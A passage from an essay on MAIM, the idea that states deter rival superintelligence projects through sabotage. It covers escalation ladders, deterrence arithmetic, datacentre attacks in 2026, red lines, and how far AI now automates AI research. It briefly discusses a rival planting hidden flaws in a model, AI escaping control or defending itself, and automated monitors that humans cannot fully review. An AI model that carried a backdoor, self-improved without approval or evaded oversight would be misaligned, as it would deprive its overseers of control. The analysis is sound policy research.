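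The lowest rung is espionage, which does no damage but lets a state learn how far its rival has got. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil the work so that the AI turns out worse than its builders expected. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, similarly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. It made uranium centrifuges break down while their operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

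The next step is overt cyberattacks, which the owner is bound to notice, followed by physical ("kinetic") attacks, such as missile strikes on a datacentre. The highest step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. Delaney adds the assassination of researchers and even nuclear strikes, but thinks China would be much less likely to use the harsher methods.

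Some simple arithmetic shows why a state would start at the bottom. Let q be the chance that a rival's project, if left alone, ends in domination or loss of control. Let s be the chance that an attack stops it, and w the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. If all these disasters are equally bad, the state should attack when

s × q > w

Suppose any attack works half the time. If a missile strike carries a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, a state should launch one only if it puts the danger from the project above 40 percent. If covert sabotage carries a 1 percent chance, the danger need only be above 2 percent. A state can therefore use covert sabotage on mere suspicion, and escalate only as it becomes more certain.

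Hendrycks and Khoja think the early steps would also provide some of that certainty. The rival would learn from mild sabotage that it has caused alarm. If it then refused to talk and fortified its datacentres, it would reveal something about its intentions. That inference seems a bit hasty, since a state with purely peaceful plans would also want to protect its datacentres after an attack.

### Why MAIM is the default, but a temporary one

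Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because governments already have most of the capabilities it requires. Spies and military hackers can watch a rival's AI companies and prepare attacks on them without a theory of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja note that spies and hackers are employed to do this even when the stakes are low.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the main alternatives, which are to leave AI developers alone, to rely on a voluntary moratorium, or to race for a monopoly. They expect rivals to sabotage a race for a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states are unlikely to accept a voluntary moratorium unless they can detect and stop cheating.

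None of them expects the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. It might not hold much longer than that, because AI development could come to need fewer chips in one place, leaving rivals with fewer obvious targets. Hendrycks and colleagues propose ending the standoff through a slow intelligence recursion under human supervision. MAIM is therefore a plan for delaying superintelligence and changing how states build it, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a ban with no end date.

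### What states will do and what they should do

MAIM's supporters make a descriptive claim and a normative one, which are easy to confuse. They predict that states will sabotage each other's bids for dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage will restrain them. They also argue that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability, much as Washington and Moscow once agreed to limit their missile defences.

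Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original proposal blurs the line between describing MAIM and recommending it. Hendrycks and colleagues write in an appendix that they are describing a dynamic, not advocating attacks, but they also advise governments on how to keep the dynamic stable. A defender of MAIM put it more clearly in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, saying that AI projects happen to be easy to sabotage today, that this is fortunate, and that states should try to keep them that way as the technology changes.

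Either claim could be true without the other. States might well sabotage each other's projects and start a terrible war by doing so. Or mutual vulnerability might be the safest arrangement available, and governments might ignore it.

Delaney estimates the probability of the descriptive claim, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay the American project by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

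These are one person's guesses, but they imply a 17 percent chance, which Delaney doesn't mention, that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. By these estimates, if MAIM gets as far as sabotage, a peaceful ending is only 1.5 times as likely as a confrontation between nuclear powers.

The normative claim depends on the alternatives. Delaney compares three futures: the United States and China slow down together, sabotage leads to nuclear war, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long delay has reason to accept some risk of war, but someone who is optimistic about safety and mostly afraid of a nuclear winter should hope that China does nothing.

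### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **When a state responds** | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival finishes its superintelligence |
| **How the threat deters** | By punishment: the attacker loses its cities | By denial: the bidder loses its project |
| **What stays exposed** | Cities | AI projects |
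| **What a state has to protect** | Enough weapons to retaliate | Its ability to sabotage |
| **What a state has to know** | That someone has attacked it, and who | How close a rival's project is to being dangerous |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's weapons would survive, and its retaliation would get through. The weapons don't escape their owners' control, and everybody understands all of this. They think MAIM lacks a clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and that it is doubtful whether MAIM meets the other three conditions.

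Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so unreliable retaliation can't make it fail. It doesn't depend on attribution either, because a state that expects to lose its project has a reason not to start it, even if it would never learn who was responsible. They add that MAD has survived even though reality has often strained its assumptions.

They are right about retaliation and attribution, but their reply leaves most of the list unanswered. Rivals still have to notice that a project has become dangerous, their sabotage still has to work, and the project's owner has to expect it. Timing matters even more than under MAD, because a country that sabotages too late may face a superintelligence it can no longer disable, whereas a country that missed the warning of a nuclear attack could still retaliate from its submarines. Even the defender who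 commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than MAD.

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

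Supporters of MAIM can answer that an AI project is more like a missile defence than a nuclear arsenal, because rivals fear it will remove their ability to retaliate. Keeping such projects vulnerable to attack would then protect MAD. This is a fair answer, but vulnerability creates a problem, as it did for the nuclear arsenals of the 1950s. The owner of a vulnerable project has a reason to hurry, because a finished superintelligence might be able to defend itself.

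### Whether superintelligence would bring domination

If sole possession of superintelligence wouldn't let a state dominate its rivals, those rivals have much less reason to risk a war over it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would, partly because no country may ever get far enough ahead. In 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month lead over China would be worth five years of progress at today's speed.

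The leader would still have to use its advantage before China caught up. Mazarr argues that many of the benefits of advanced AI will take years to arrive, because people have to test the discoveries and manufacture the products. Six months is not long to build a missile defence for a continent, but it might be long enough to write a cyberweapon that cripples China's AI projects. That would give the leader more time for everything else. Much of the dispute about domination is about whether a state could extend its lead in this way.

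Theft could also keep the gap small. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American one. The commenter who defended MAIM counts such theft as a maiming attack, because it reduces the leader's relative advantage. That is a very broad reading of MAIM, which is meant to stop either state from recklessly building a superintelligence, because theft would leave both states with one. Delaney notes that theft might not make them equal, because China has less computing power to run the stolen model.

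The nuclear obstacle is harder to get around. Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, partly because a state can keep its nuclear command systems physically cut off from outside networks. Delaney thinks even an ingenious attack would probably miss part of the arsenal, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon likewise thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent.

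Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any particular weapon than on how quickly a superintelligence could produce new ones. A state that can defend its missiles against every known kind of attack may still lose them to one it can't foresee. This scenario is possible but very hard to argue against, because it would be just as plausible whatever defences a state had.

Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and probably by several technical routes. He thinks fields such as biology and military strategy involve too much complexity and chance for intelligence alone to bring quick results. If so, no single moment would let one country impose its will on the rest. This gradual picture fits the past few years fairly well, but it is less clear that it would fit a recursion. The acceleration that Amodei reports since the summer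 of 2026 is some evidence against a long, gradual transition.

These objections all concern domination, and they do little to ease the fear of losing control of an AI. China's warheads wouldn't protect it from an AI that nobody commanded, and stealing the model would only give a second country the chance to lose control of it. But a government that sabotaged its rival out of this fear would have to restrain its own project too, or it would be taking the same risk itself. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI.

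### Whether leaders would believe it

Deterrence depends more on what leaders believe about superintelligence than on what is true. If domination is possible but Chinese leaders don't believe it, they won't threaten anyone, and the United States could get its monopoly unopposed. If they wrongly believe domination is possible, they may start a war to prevent something that could never happen. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

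Wildeford and Delaney note that leaders would need to be very confident before treating a training run as an act of war. Governments now regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a datacentre as an outrage. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If these sceptics are wrong, the American project could take them by surprise.

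Trump, by contrast, now talks as if the winner will take everything. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth sees Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins as a reason why Washington won't slow down. The slogan may also have an effect in Beijing. Trump may not have had superintelligence in mind, but a Chinese analyst would find his words very useful for persuading sceptical superiors that the Americans are after a monopoly.

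Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that governments will understand the argument. They write that many American security analysts already do, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts are less alert. Attitudes to sabotage could also change, as they did toward mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

But analysts don't decide whether to attack another country, and their superiors may take longer to convince. The nuclear example is also less encouraging than it looks, because leaders came to accept MAD after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. They may not be convinced of what superintelligence can do until a state that already has it demonstrates it.

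## Whether a threat of sabotage would stop a determined state

Even if leaders in Washington and Beijing accept the argument for MAIM, and each expects the other to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, a government that badly wants it or is terrified of coming second might still try.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, sets out what a threat would need to prevent this. The state making the threat must have the capability to carry it out and the will to do so despite the consequences for itself. The threat must also have potency, meaning it would do enough harm to offset what the other state hopes to gain.

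A formula can combine these. Let q now be the chance that a rival carries out its threat against a state that races, and s the chance that the attack stops the project. G is the gain from finishing, L is the loss if the attack succeeds, and E is the cost of any escalation that follows an attack. Racing is then worth

(1 − qs)G − qsL − qE

Will determines q and capability determines s. Potency depends on how large L and E are compared with G.

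Suppose, purely for illustration, that G is 100, L is 20 and E is 0. If the rival is 80 percent likely to attack and its attack works half the time, racing is worth 52. If both chances are 95 percent, racing is worth about −8. A state that values holding back at 0 would race in the first case and hold back in the second. It stops racing only when the overall chance of losing the project exceeds five in six, which would be hard for a saboteur to achieve.

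Now suppose the state thinks that holding back would leave it at its rival's mercy, and values that at −50. It races even when racing is worth −8. More reliable sabotage wouldn't change its mind, because even if it were certain to lose its project, it would lose only 20.

Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if he believes that standing still is safe. A threat of sabotage likewise needs a credible assurance that a state that holds back won't be dominated by its rival.

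MAIM provides some of this assurance because a state that holds back can still sabotage a rival that doesn't. If its attacks are as reliable as its rival's, with both chances at 95 percent, it has only about a 10 percent chance of falling behind. Holding back is then worth about −5, slightly better than the −8 for racing. With the weaker sabotage of the first case, holding back is worth −30 and racing is worth 52. Reliable sabotage therefore deters states from racing and also reassures those that hold back.

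### Stopping a project or only delaying it

A frontier AI project is a large target for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres so big and hot that they are hard to put underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its effort to stay ahead.

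Attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have made datacentres a new front in war, Hall (2026) writes in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*. On 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. The Uptime Institute calls it the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Within days, Amazon warned that recovery would be slow (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

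In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three datacentres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, and soon afterwards hit another that Russia's largest bank was building. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says such buildings are vulnerable because they are large, and so hard to defend, and cannot be moved. Iran and Ukraine are not superpowers, yet both have carried out such attacks, mostly with drones.

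The data in the buildings was harder to destroy. In September, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites, and *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the loss as permanent. But most customers were already running again in other regions, using backups or copies they could still reach. A trained AI model is also a file, so its developer can keep copies in several places.

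Chips are harder to replace than files. The datacentres that Ukraine hit housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American-designed chips that Russia will struggle to buy again. An American company in the same position could order more, although it might wait a long time for them. China is in between, since it makes its own chips but can't freely buy the best ones. The same attack would therefore probably set a Chinese project back further than an American one. That is a problem for MAIM, because the United States is in the lead and so most needs deterring.

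Cyberattacks have a mixed record too. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the usual example of a state sabotaging a rival's secret project from a distance, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued enriching uranium.

Stuxnet also worked best while the Iranians didn't know it existed. Hendrycks and colleagues want each state's readiness to sabotage rivals' AI projects to be common knowledge, since a threat can't deter a state that doesn't know about it. But if a state reveals exactly what its cyberweapon can do, the rival can fix the vulnerability it exploits. If the state describes the weapon only in general terms, the rival may not believe it. Using the weapon would show that it works, but the state may not be able to use it again.

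Abecassis reports that sabotage also failed to stop AI development in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and discuss how to respond to a crisis. Players acting for the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halted AI development.

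As Abecassis says, this is a limited sample, and players can only act out what they and the organisers already believe about sabotage. His reasons for expecting the same result in reality are more persuasive. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice the damage and go back to an earlier saved version. Organisations also own different kinds of hardware in different places, so somebody would probably contain an attack before it reached all of the hardware. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can rebuild a destroyed datacentre or move its training elsewhere.

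A delay can be as effective as a halt if it is longer than the leader's lead. The six-month delay in Delaney's estimate would erase the American lead if China is six months behind. If Trump is right that the lead is at least a year, America would still be ahead. If American sabotage then delayed China by six months too, the original gap would return, with both countries set back six months.

Continuous sabotage has much the same problem. A project that needs 24 months of work and loses a third of every month to sabotage still finishes in 36 months. The extra twelve months could be very valuable if somebody used them to make AI safer. But a leader that expects to finish eventually has less reason to give up at the start.

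Sabotage might nevertheless do harm beyond delaying development. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to trust the model for military uses, where it would need it most if it wanted to dominate. A convincing bluff would take China very little effort. This is one of the better arguments for the power of sabotage, because restoring a saved version helps only if the developer knows which version is clean.

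Overall, the evidence suggests that sabotage would delay a determined state rather than stop it. Known attacks have damaged buildings and machines, sometimes very cheaply, but none has ended a determined state's programme by itself. A frontier AI project may be more fragile than a uranium plant, since it depends on a few suppliers and a huge amount of electricity at one site. Still, an s close to 95 percent looks optimistic unless the saboteur can strike repeatedly.

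### Whether the saboteur would dare

Sabotage is an attack, and its victim can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney think this is the biggest weakness in MAIM's credibility. They point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which warned that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that did enough damage. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than a nuclear war.

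Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat to show that a threat can deter without being precise. US generals have hinted at a nuclear response to destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But the example is awkward for MAIM, because if vague nuclear threats deter China from attacking American power stations, they may well deter it from attacking American datacentres too.

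Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter sabotage. In the earlier example, covert sabotage with a 1 percent chance of nuclear war made sense once the danger from the project passed 2 percent. If an American threat raises the chance of war to 10 percent, China would have to put the project's danger above 20 percent before it attacked. It might wait for better evidence, and by then the project might be finished.

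Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also doubt that a state could physically carry out the more violent threats. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies to an attempt to cripple a country's whole AI industry. A state that wanted to stop one recursion would have fewer targets to hit because, as Delaney notes, computing power is still very centralised.

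An attack on a shorter list of targets could still be a large one. The datacentres that train AI may also run everyday services, as two of the Yandex sites did, and the Ukrainian strikes disrupted emails, payments and navigation across Russia. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that a country could see an attack on it as more hostile than the attacker intended.

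The attacks of 2026 are much weaker evidence of will than of capability, because Iran and Ukraine were both already at war. Iran struck Amazon's buildings in the Gulf rather than in the United States. Ukraine did strike deep into the economy of a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear attack, which might encourage other saboteurs, but it was defending itself against an invader that had hit Ukrainian datacentres. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

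Researchers disagree widely about how willing states would be to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to act before it accepts a large disadvantage, but Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider a preventive war much less likely. Some states might also be more willing than others. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it can't otherwise compete in AI and would lose less if the Americans sabotaged its AI in return.

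The attacks most likely to work are the ones a state is least likely to carry out. Suppose a rival is 90 percent likely to try covert sabotage, which works 30 percent of the time, and 20 percent likely to launch missiles, which work 80 percent of the time. Covert sabotage alone has a 27 percent chance of stopping the project, and missiles alone have a 16 percent chance. If the rival might use both, and the chances are independent, the combined chance is only 39 percent. In the first example, deterring a state that valued holding back at 0 required an 83 percent chance of stopping the project. These numbers are guesses, but anyone who thinks MAIM would work has to explain which of them is far too low.

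In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum generally favour deterrence over racing, but they worry that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. They call that situation dangerously unstable.

A state might not believe a threat of sabotage even when its rival is willing to carry it out. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington could mistake a real threat for a bluff. An escalation ladder would help, since carrying out small attacks first would show that the rival is serious. But Mazarr points out that the racing state can prevent the larger attacks if it reaches superintelligence before they begin. A slow series of warnings gives it time to do that.

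### Whether losing the project is enough of a loss

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised an objection that would apply even if sabotage usually worked. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state would lose "essentially the same" by stopping its AI programme voluntarily as by suffering a maiming attack, because the programme would be gone either way. If so, the state might as well press on with the programme and risk the attack.

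This is a powerful objection. Suppose E is 0 and a state ends up as badly off after sabotage as it would by holding back. It should then race unless sabotage is certain to succeed, because racing gives it some chance of winning and leaves it no worse off if it fails. Sabotage can deter only if it leaves the state worse off than holding back would, for example through wrecked chips and wasted money. If holding back is worth 0, winning is worth 100 and the chance of losing the project is 40 percent, this added harm would have to exceed 150 to deter the state. At 90 percent, it need only exceed about 11.

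The same reasoning makes the frightened state a little easier to deter than it first appeared. When holding back was worth −50 and L was 20, the state was better off having its project wrecked than holding back. That could be true if an attack gave it an excuse to wreck its rival's project in return. But if sabotage leaves it just as far behind as restraint would, and 20 worse off as well, losing the project is worth −70. With both chances at 95 percent, racing is then worth about −53, so the state narrowly prefers to hold back. A state that fears falling behind can still be deterred in this case, but the sabotage has to be almost perfect.

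Abecassis thinks the threat of a mere delay would not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. The state making the threat would probably need to threaten other things its rival values besides the project. This would change deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which he considers much more likely to escalate out of control.

The formula can be used to roughly estimate how much punishment could add to deterrence. Suppose a missile strike is 20 percent likely to happen and 80 percent likely to work. If E is 0, racing is worth about 81. If the strike would start a war five times as bad as winning is good, E is 500 and racing is worth about −19. The state is then deterred mainly by fear of the war, not by the sabotage itself. But the saboteur would suffer from the war too, so a larger E makes it less likely to attack, which lowers q. If q fell to 10 percent, racing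 would be worth about 40 again.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to stop superintelligence to be useful. Even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. Its rivals could also reserve their worst threats for the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and so push the state towards safer ones.

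A state that can't be persuaded to stop might well accept a slower project under human supervision. Suppose a recursion offers a gain of 100 but has a 60 percent chance of ending in sabotage, while the slower project offers 60 and has a 20 percent chance. If the loss from sabotage, L, is 20, the recursion is worth 28 and the slower project is worth 44. The state would choose the slower project, even though it would have preferred the recursion without the threat.

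This is probably the best case for MAIM, but it is much more modest than the claim that no state would dare to try to build superintelligence. It also requires rivals to tell the two kinds of project apart. A project that slows down to avoid sabotage may still end in a superintelligence that only one state owns, which is half of what its rivals feared.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. They may be right, because the formula treats a gamble as worth its average payoff, whereas governments often dislike gambles. Abecassis agrees that leaders might refuse to risk a huge investment even if racing had the better average payoff, but he adds that fear, ambition or political pressure could make them more reckless than usual.

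Backing down may also be harder than never starting. The companies are already racing, and if the move to a recursion is gradual, a threat will often have to compel a state to stop rather than deter it from starting. Delaney suggests that the United States could save face by saying it is slowing down because of its own worries about safety. This would at least be plausible, since so many American employees and executives are already asking for a slowdown.

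### When sabotage becomes routine

Two states could end up constantly sabotaging each other without deterring anything. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root of RAND (2026) explores this possibility in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, a prisoner's dilemma played once, both countries would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

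Root then adds other features of an AI race, letting the players gain destabilising "wonder weapons", meet repeatedly, or strike preemptively. Each addition makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition could help states hold back. Root's last version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, and these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

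In Root's simplest game, the threat of sabotage gives neither player a reason to hold back, so the game does not support MAIM even though the players do what Hendrycks and colleagues predict. A successful threat is one that nobody has to carry out, but here sabotage is each player's best choice whatever the other does, so neither can avoid it by holding back.

In the first example, with both chances at 95 percent, racing is worth about −8, so a state that values holding back at 0 should hold back. Now suppose its rival is just as likely to wreck its ordinary AI projects if it holds back, again for a loss of 20. Holding back is then worth about −18, so the state races, even though sabotage is as likely and as effective as before.

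Routine sabotage might still slow both countries down, as it did in Abecassis's exercises. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that mutual deterrence slows each side's AI development, whereas an ordinary race speeds it up. The slowdown could give safety researchers more time. But a developer that has lost four months to sabotage, and thinks its rival has lost only two, will be tempted to make up the difference by testing less.

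For sabotage to deter, a state has to stop attacking when its rival stops racing, and the rival has to notice. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the victim never learns who attacked it. That may be true of the threat, but the victim also has to know when the attacks have stopped. If American engineers can't tell whether a failed training run was sabotage or bad luck, they also can't tell whether China has stopped sabotaging them.

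## Red lines, and whether rivals could see them being crossed

A state that wants to sabotage only dangerous AI projects must be able to tell which ones are dangerous. It must also announce in advance which kinds of projects it would sabotage, or its rivals won't know what to avoid. Both require a red line, a threshold that triggers the threatened response. Under mutual assured destruction, the red line was a nuclear attack, and no single step in building an AI is as easy to recognise.

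### Four tests of a red line

At the United Nations in September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line near the top. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to begin the final stage of enrichment. Over the following months, Iran turned some of its stock into reactor fuel and stayed below the line.

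Whatever Iran's reasons, the line was well designed. Iran could hardly make a uranium bomb without crossing it, international inspectors regularly measured the stock, and a limit in kilograms was easy to understand. Abecassis's MIRI essay puts these three requirements at the top of a checklist for deterrence. He also stresses that the state making the threat needs time to respond, and Netanyahu reckoned that Iran would still need weeks or months after crossing the line to produce enough material for a bomb.

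A state could draw a red line for AI in at least five places. The answers in the table are rough judgements, and some would change if the technology changed.

| Possible line | Does every route to superintelligence cross it? | Can rivals see it? | Can they state it clearly? | Does it leave time to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A capability level such as "AGI"** | Yes, by most definitions | Barely, because the evidence is inside the company | No | Perhaps very little |
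| **A fully autonomous intelligence recursion** | Probably, if research led by people is too slow | With difficulty | Fairly clearly, apart from the word "fully" | Months, or possibly days |
| **The size of a training run** | Not if better algorithms need less computing | Partly | Yes, as a number | Probably months |
| **The concentration of chips in datacentres** | Yes, unless developers can spread the work over small sites | Mostly | Yes | Probably a year or more |
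| **Chip manufacture** | Yes, unless existing chips are enough | Yes | Yes | Probably years |

"AGI" is the weakest of these. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend fairly loose red lines, call it a vacuous threshold that wouldn't shape a rival's expectations.

The size of a training run looks like a much better red line because it is a number. European Union law already presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But such limits go out of date as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds every year, a limit that is right today will be nine times too high in two years.

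### Why the visible lines forbid so much

Chip manufacture is the easiest red line to watch, because a handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced chips and nobody can hide such a factory or build one quickly. But the same chips run translation services, chatbots and medical research, so a state that enforced this line would stop those uses along with the dangerous one.

A ban on recursion, by contrast, would barely affect ordinary users at first. But recursion happens inside a company's computers, and from the outside, a datacentre where 10,000 AIs are designing their successor looks much like one where 10,000 AIs are answering customers' emails.

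Abecassis prefers the early lines, at chip manufacture or the concentration of chips. He worries that a state could move very quickly from a use that everyone accepts, such as AI that writes software by itself, to a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Monitoring would have to be almost impossibly fast and precise to catch that. An early line would block the development of advanced AI for as long as it held, and he accepts that this would delay some of the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues want ordinary AI development to continue, so they need a line close to the danger.

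It is also late to draw the early lines, because both countries already have huge datacentres. A government that announced a low limit today would be telling its rival to dismantle some of them, which is compellence. A limit above today's level would be easier to accept, but the chips already in place might be enough for a recursion.

### One small step at a time

A state may also cross a line so gradually that nobody reacts. Schelling described a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, which isn't quite going in. Then he stands up and wades a little, and before long his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step is too small to fight over. Abecassis expects this problem in AI research, since the help models give researchers grows smoothly.

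Some arithmetic shows how awkward this could be. Let f be the share of research work that AI does almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The work as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Automating 50 percent of research work makes it go twice as fast, automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, which engineers use to find bottlenecks. Anthropic encountered such a bottleneck when Claude began writing code faster than people could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

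A laboratory that goes from handing 90 percent of its tasks to AI to handing over 99 percent would look much the same to a visitor, but it may work ten times faster. In practice, a shortage of chips for experiments would limit the speedup. Even so, the biggest gains come from automating the last few tasks, which are the hardest for a foreign government to track.

AI research could also speed up substantially before it becomes fully autonomous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking this possibility. If METR is right, a red line at full autonomy could come after much of the acceleration it was supposed to prevent.

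Abecassis sees several difficulties with the obvious remedy, which is to move the line back from running a recursion to building a model capable of one. Developers can't easily avoid building such a model, because one that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. They also can't predict very well what their next model will be able to do. And a model can become considerably more capable after its main training, as its developers refine it and give it better tools.

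### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic grades AI's role in its own AI research on a scale from AL0 (no role) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude "led" 26 percent of the measured work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Leading means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it had not reached full autonomy in any area.

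OpenAI reports that each of its active experimenters ran more experiments in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. It warns that such figures are hard to interpret, and adds that its computing power had also grown a lot.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. People were still in control, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

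Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on its report, tries to explain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how people could become 12 times as productive while progress only doubled. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to roughly ten. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but it means that a doubling in a laboratory's pace of progress could hide a much larger change in how the laboratory works.

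Whether anyone has crossed a red line depends on where the line is drawn. Hendrycks and colleagues draw it at fully autonomous recursion, and on the published evidence nobody has crossed that line. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a stricter version, proposed by a group of international scientists, in which no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval.

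It is harder to say whether Anthropic complies with the stricter version. In August about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Automatic monitors checked their actions and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. People still set the goals and oversee the work, but they can't meaningfully approve each step.

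Anthropic's own red line is the threshold in its safety policy at which AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR then calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. According to a document dated one day earlier, the company's newest released model had not met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company is heading.

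The recursion line is therefore much closer than it was a year ago, and less clear. Anthropic admits in its filing that it has in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. If a company with all the data can miss such a change, a foreign intelligence service could easily miss it too.

### What a rival can see from outside

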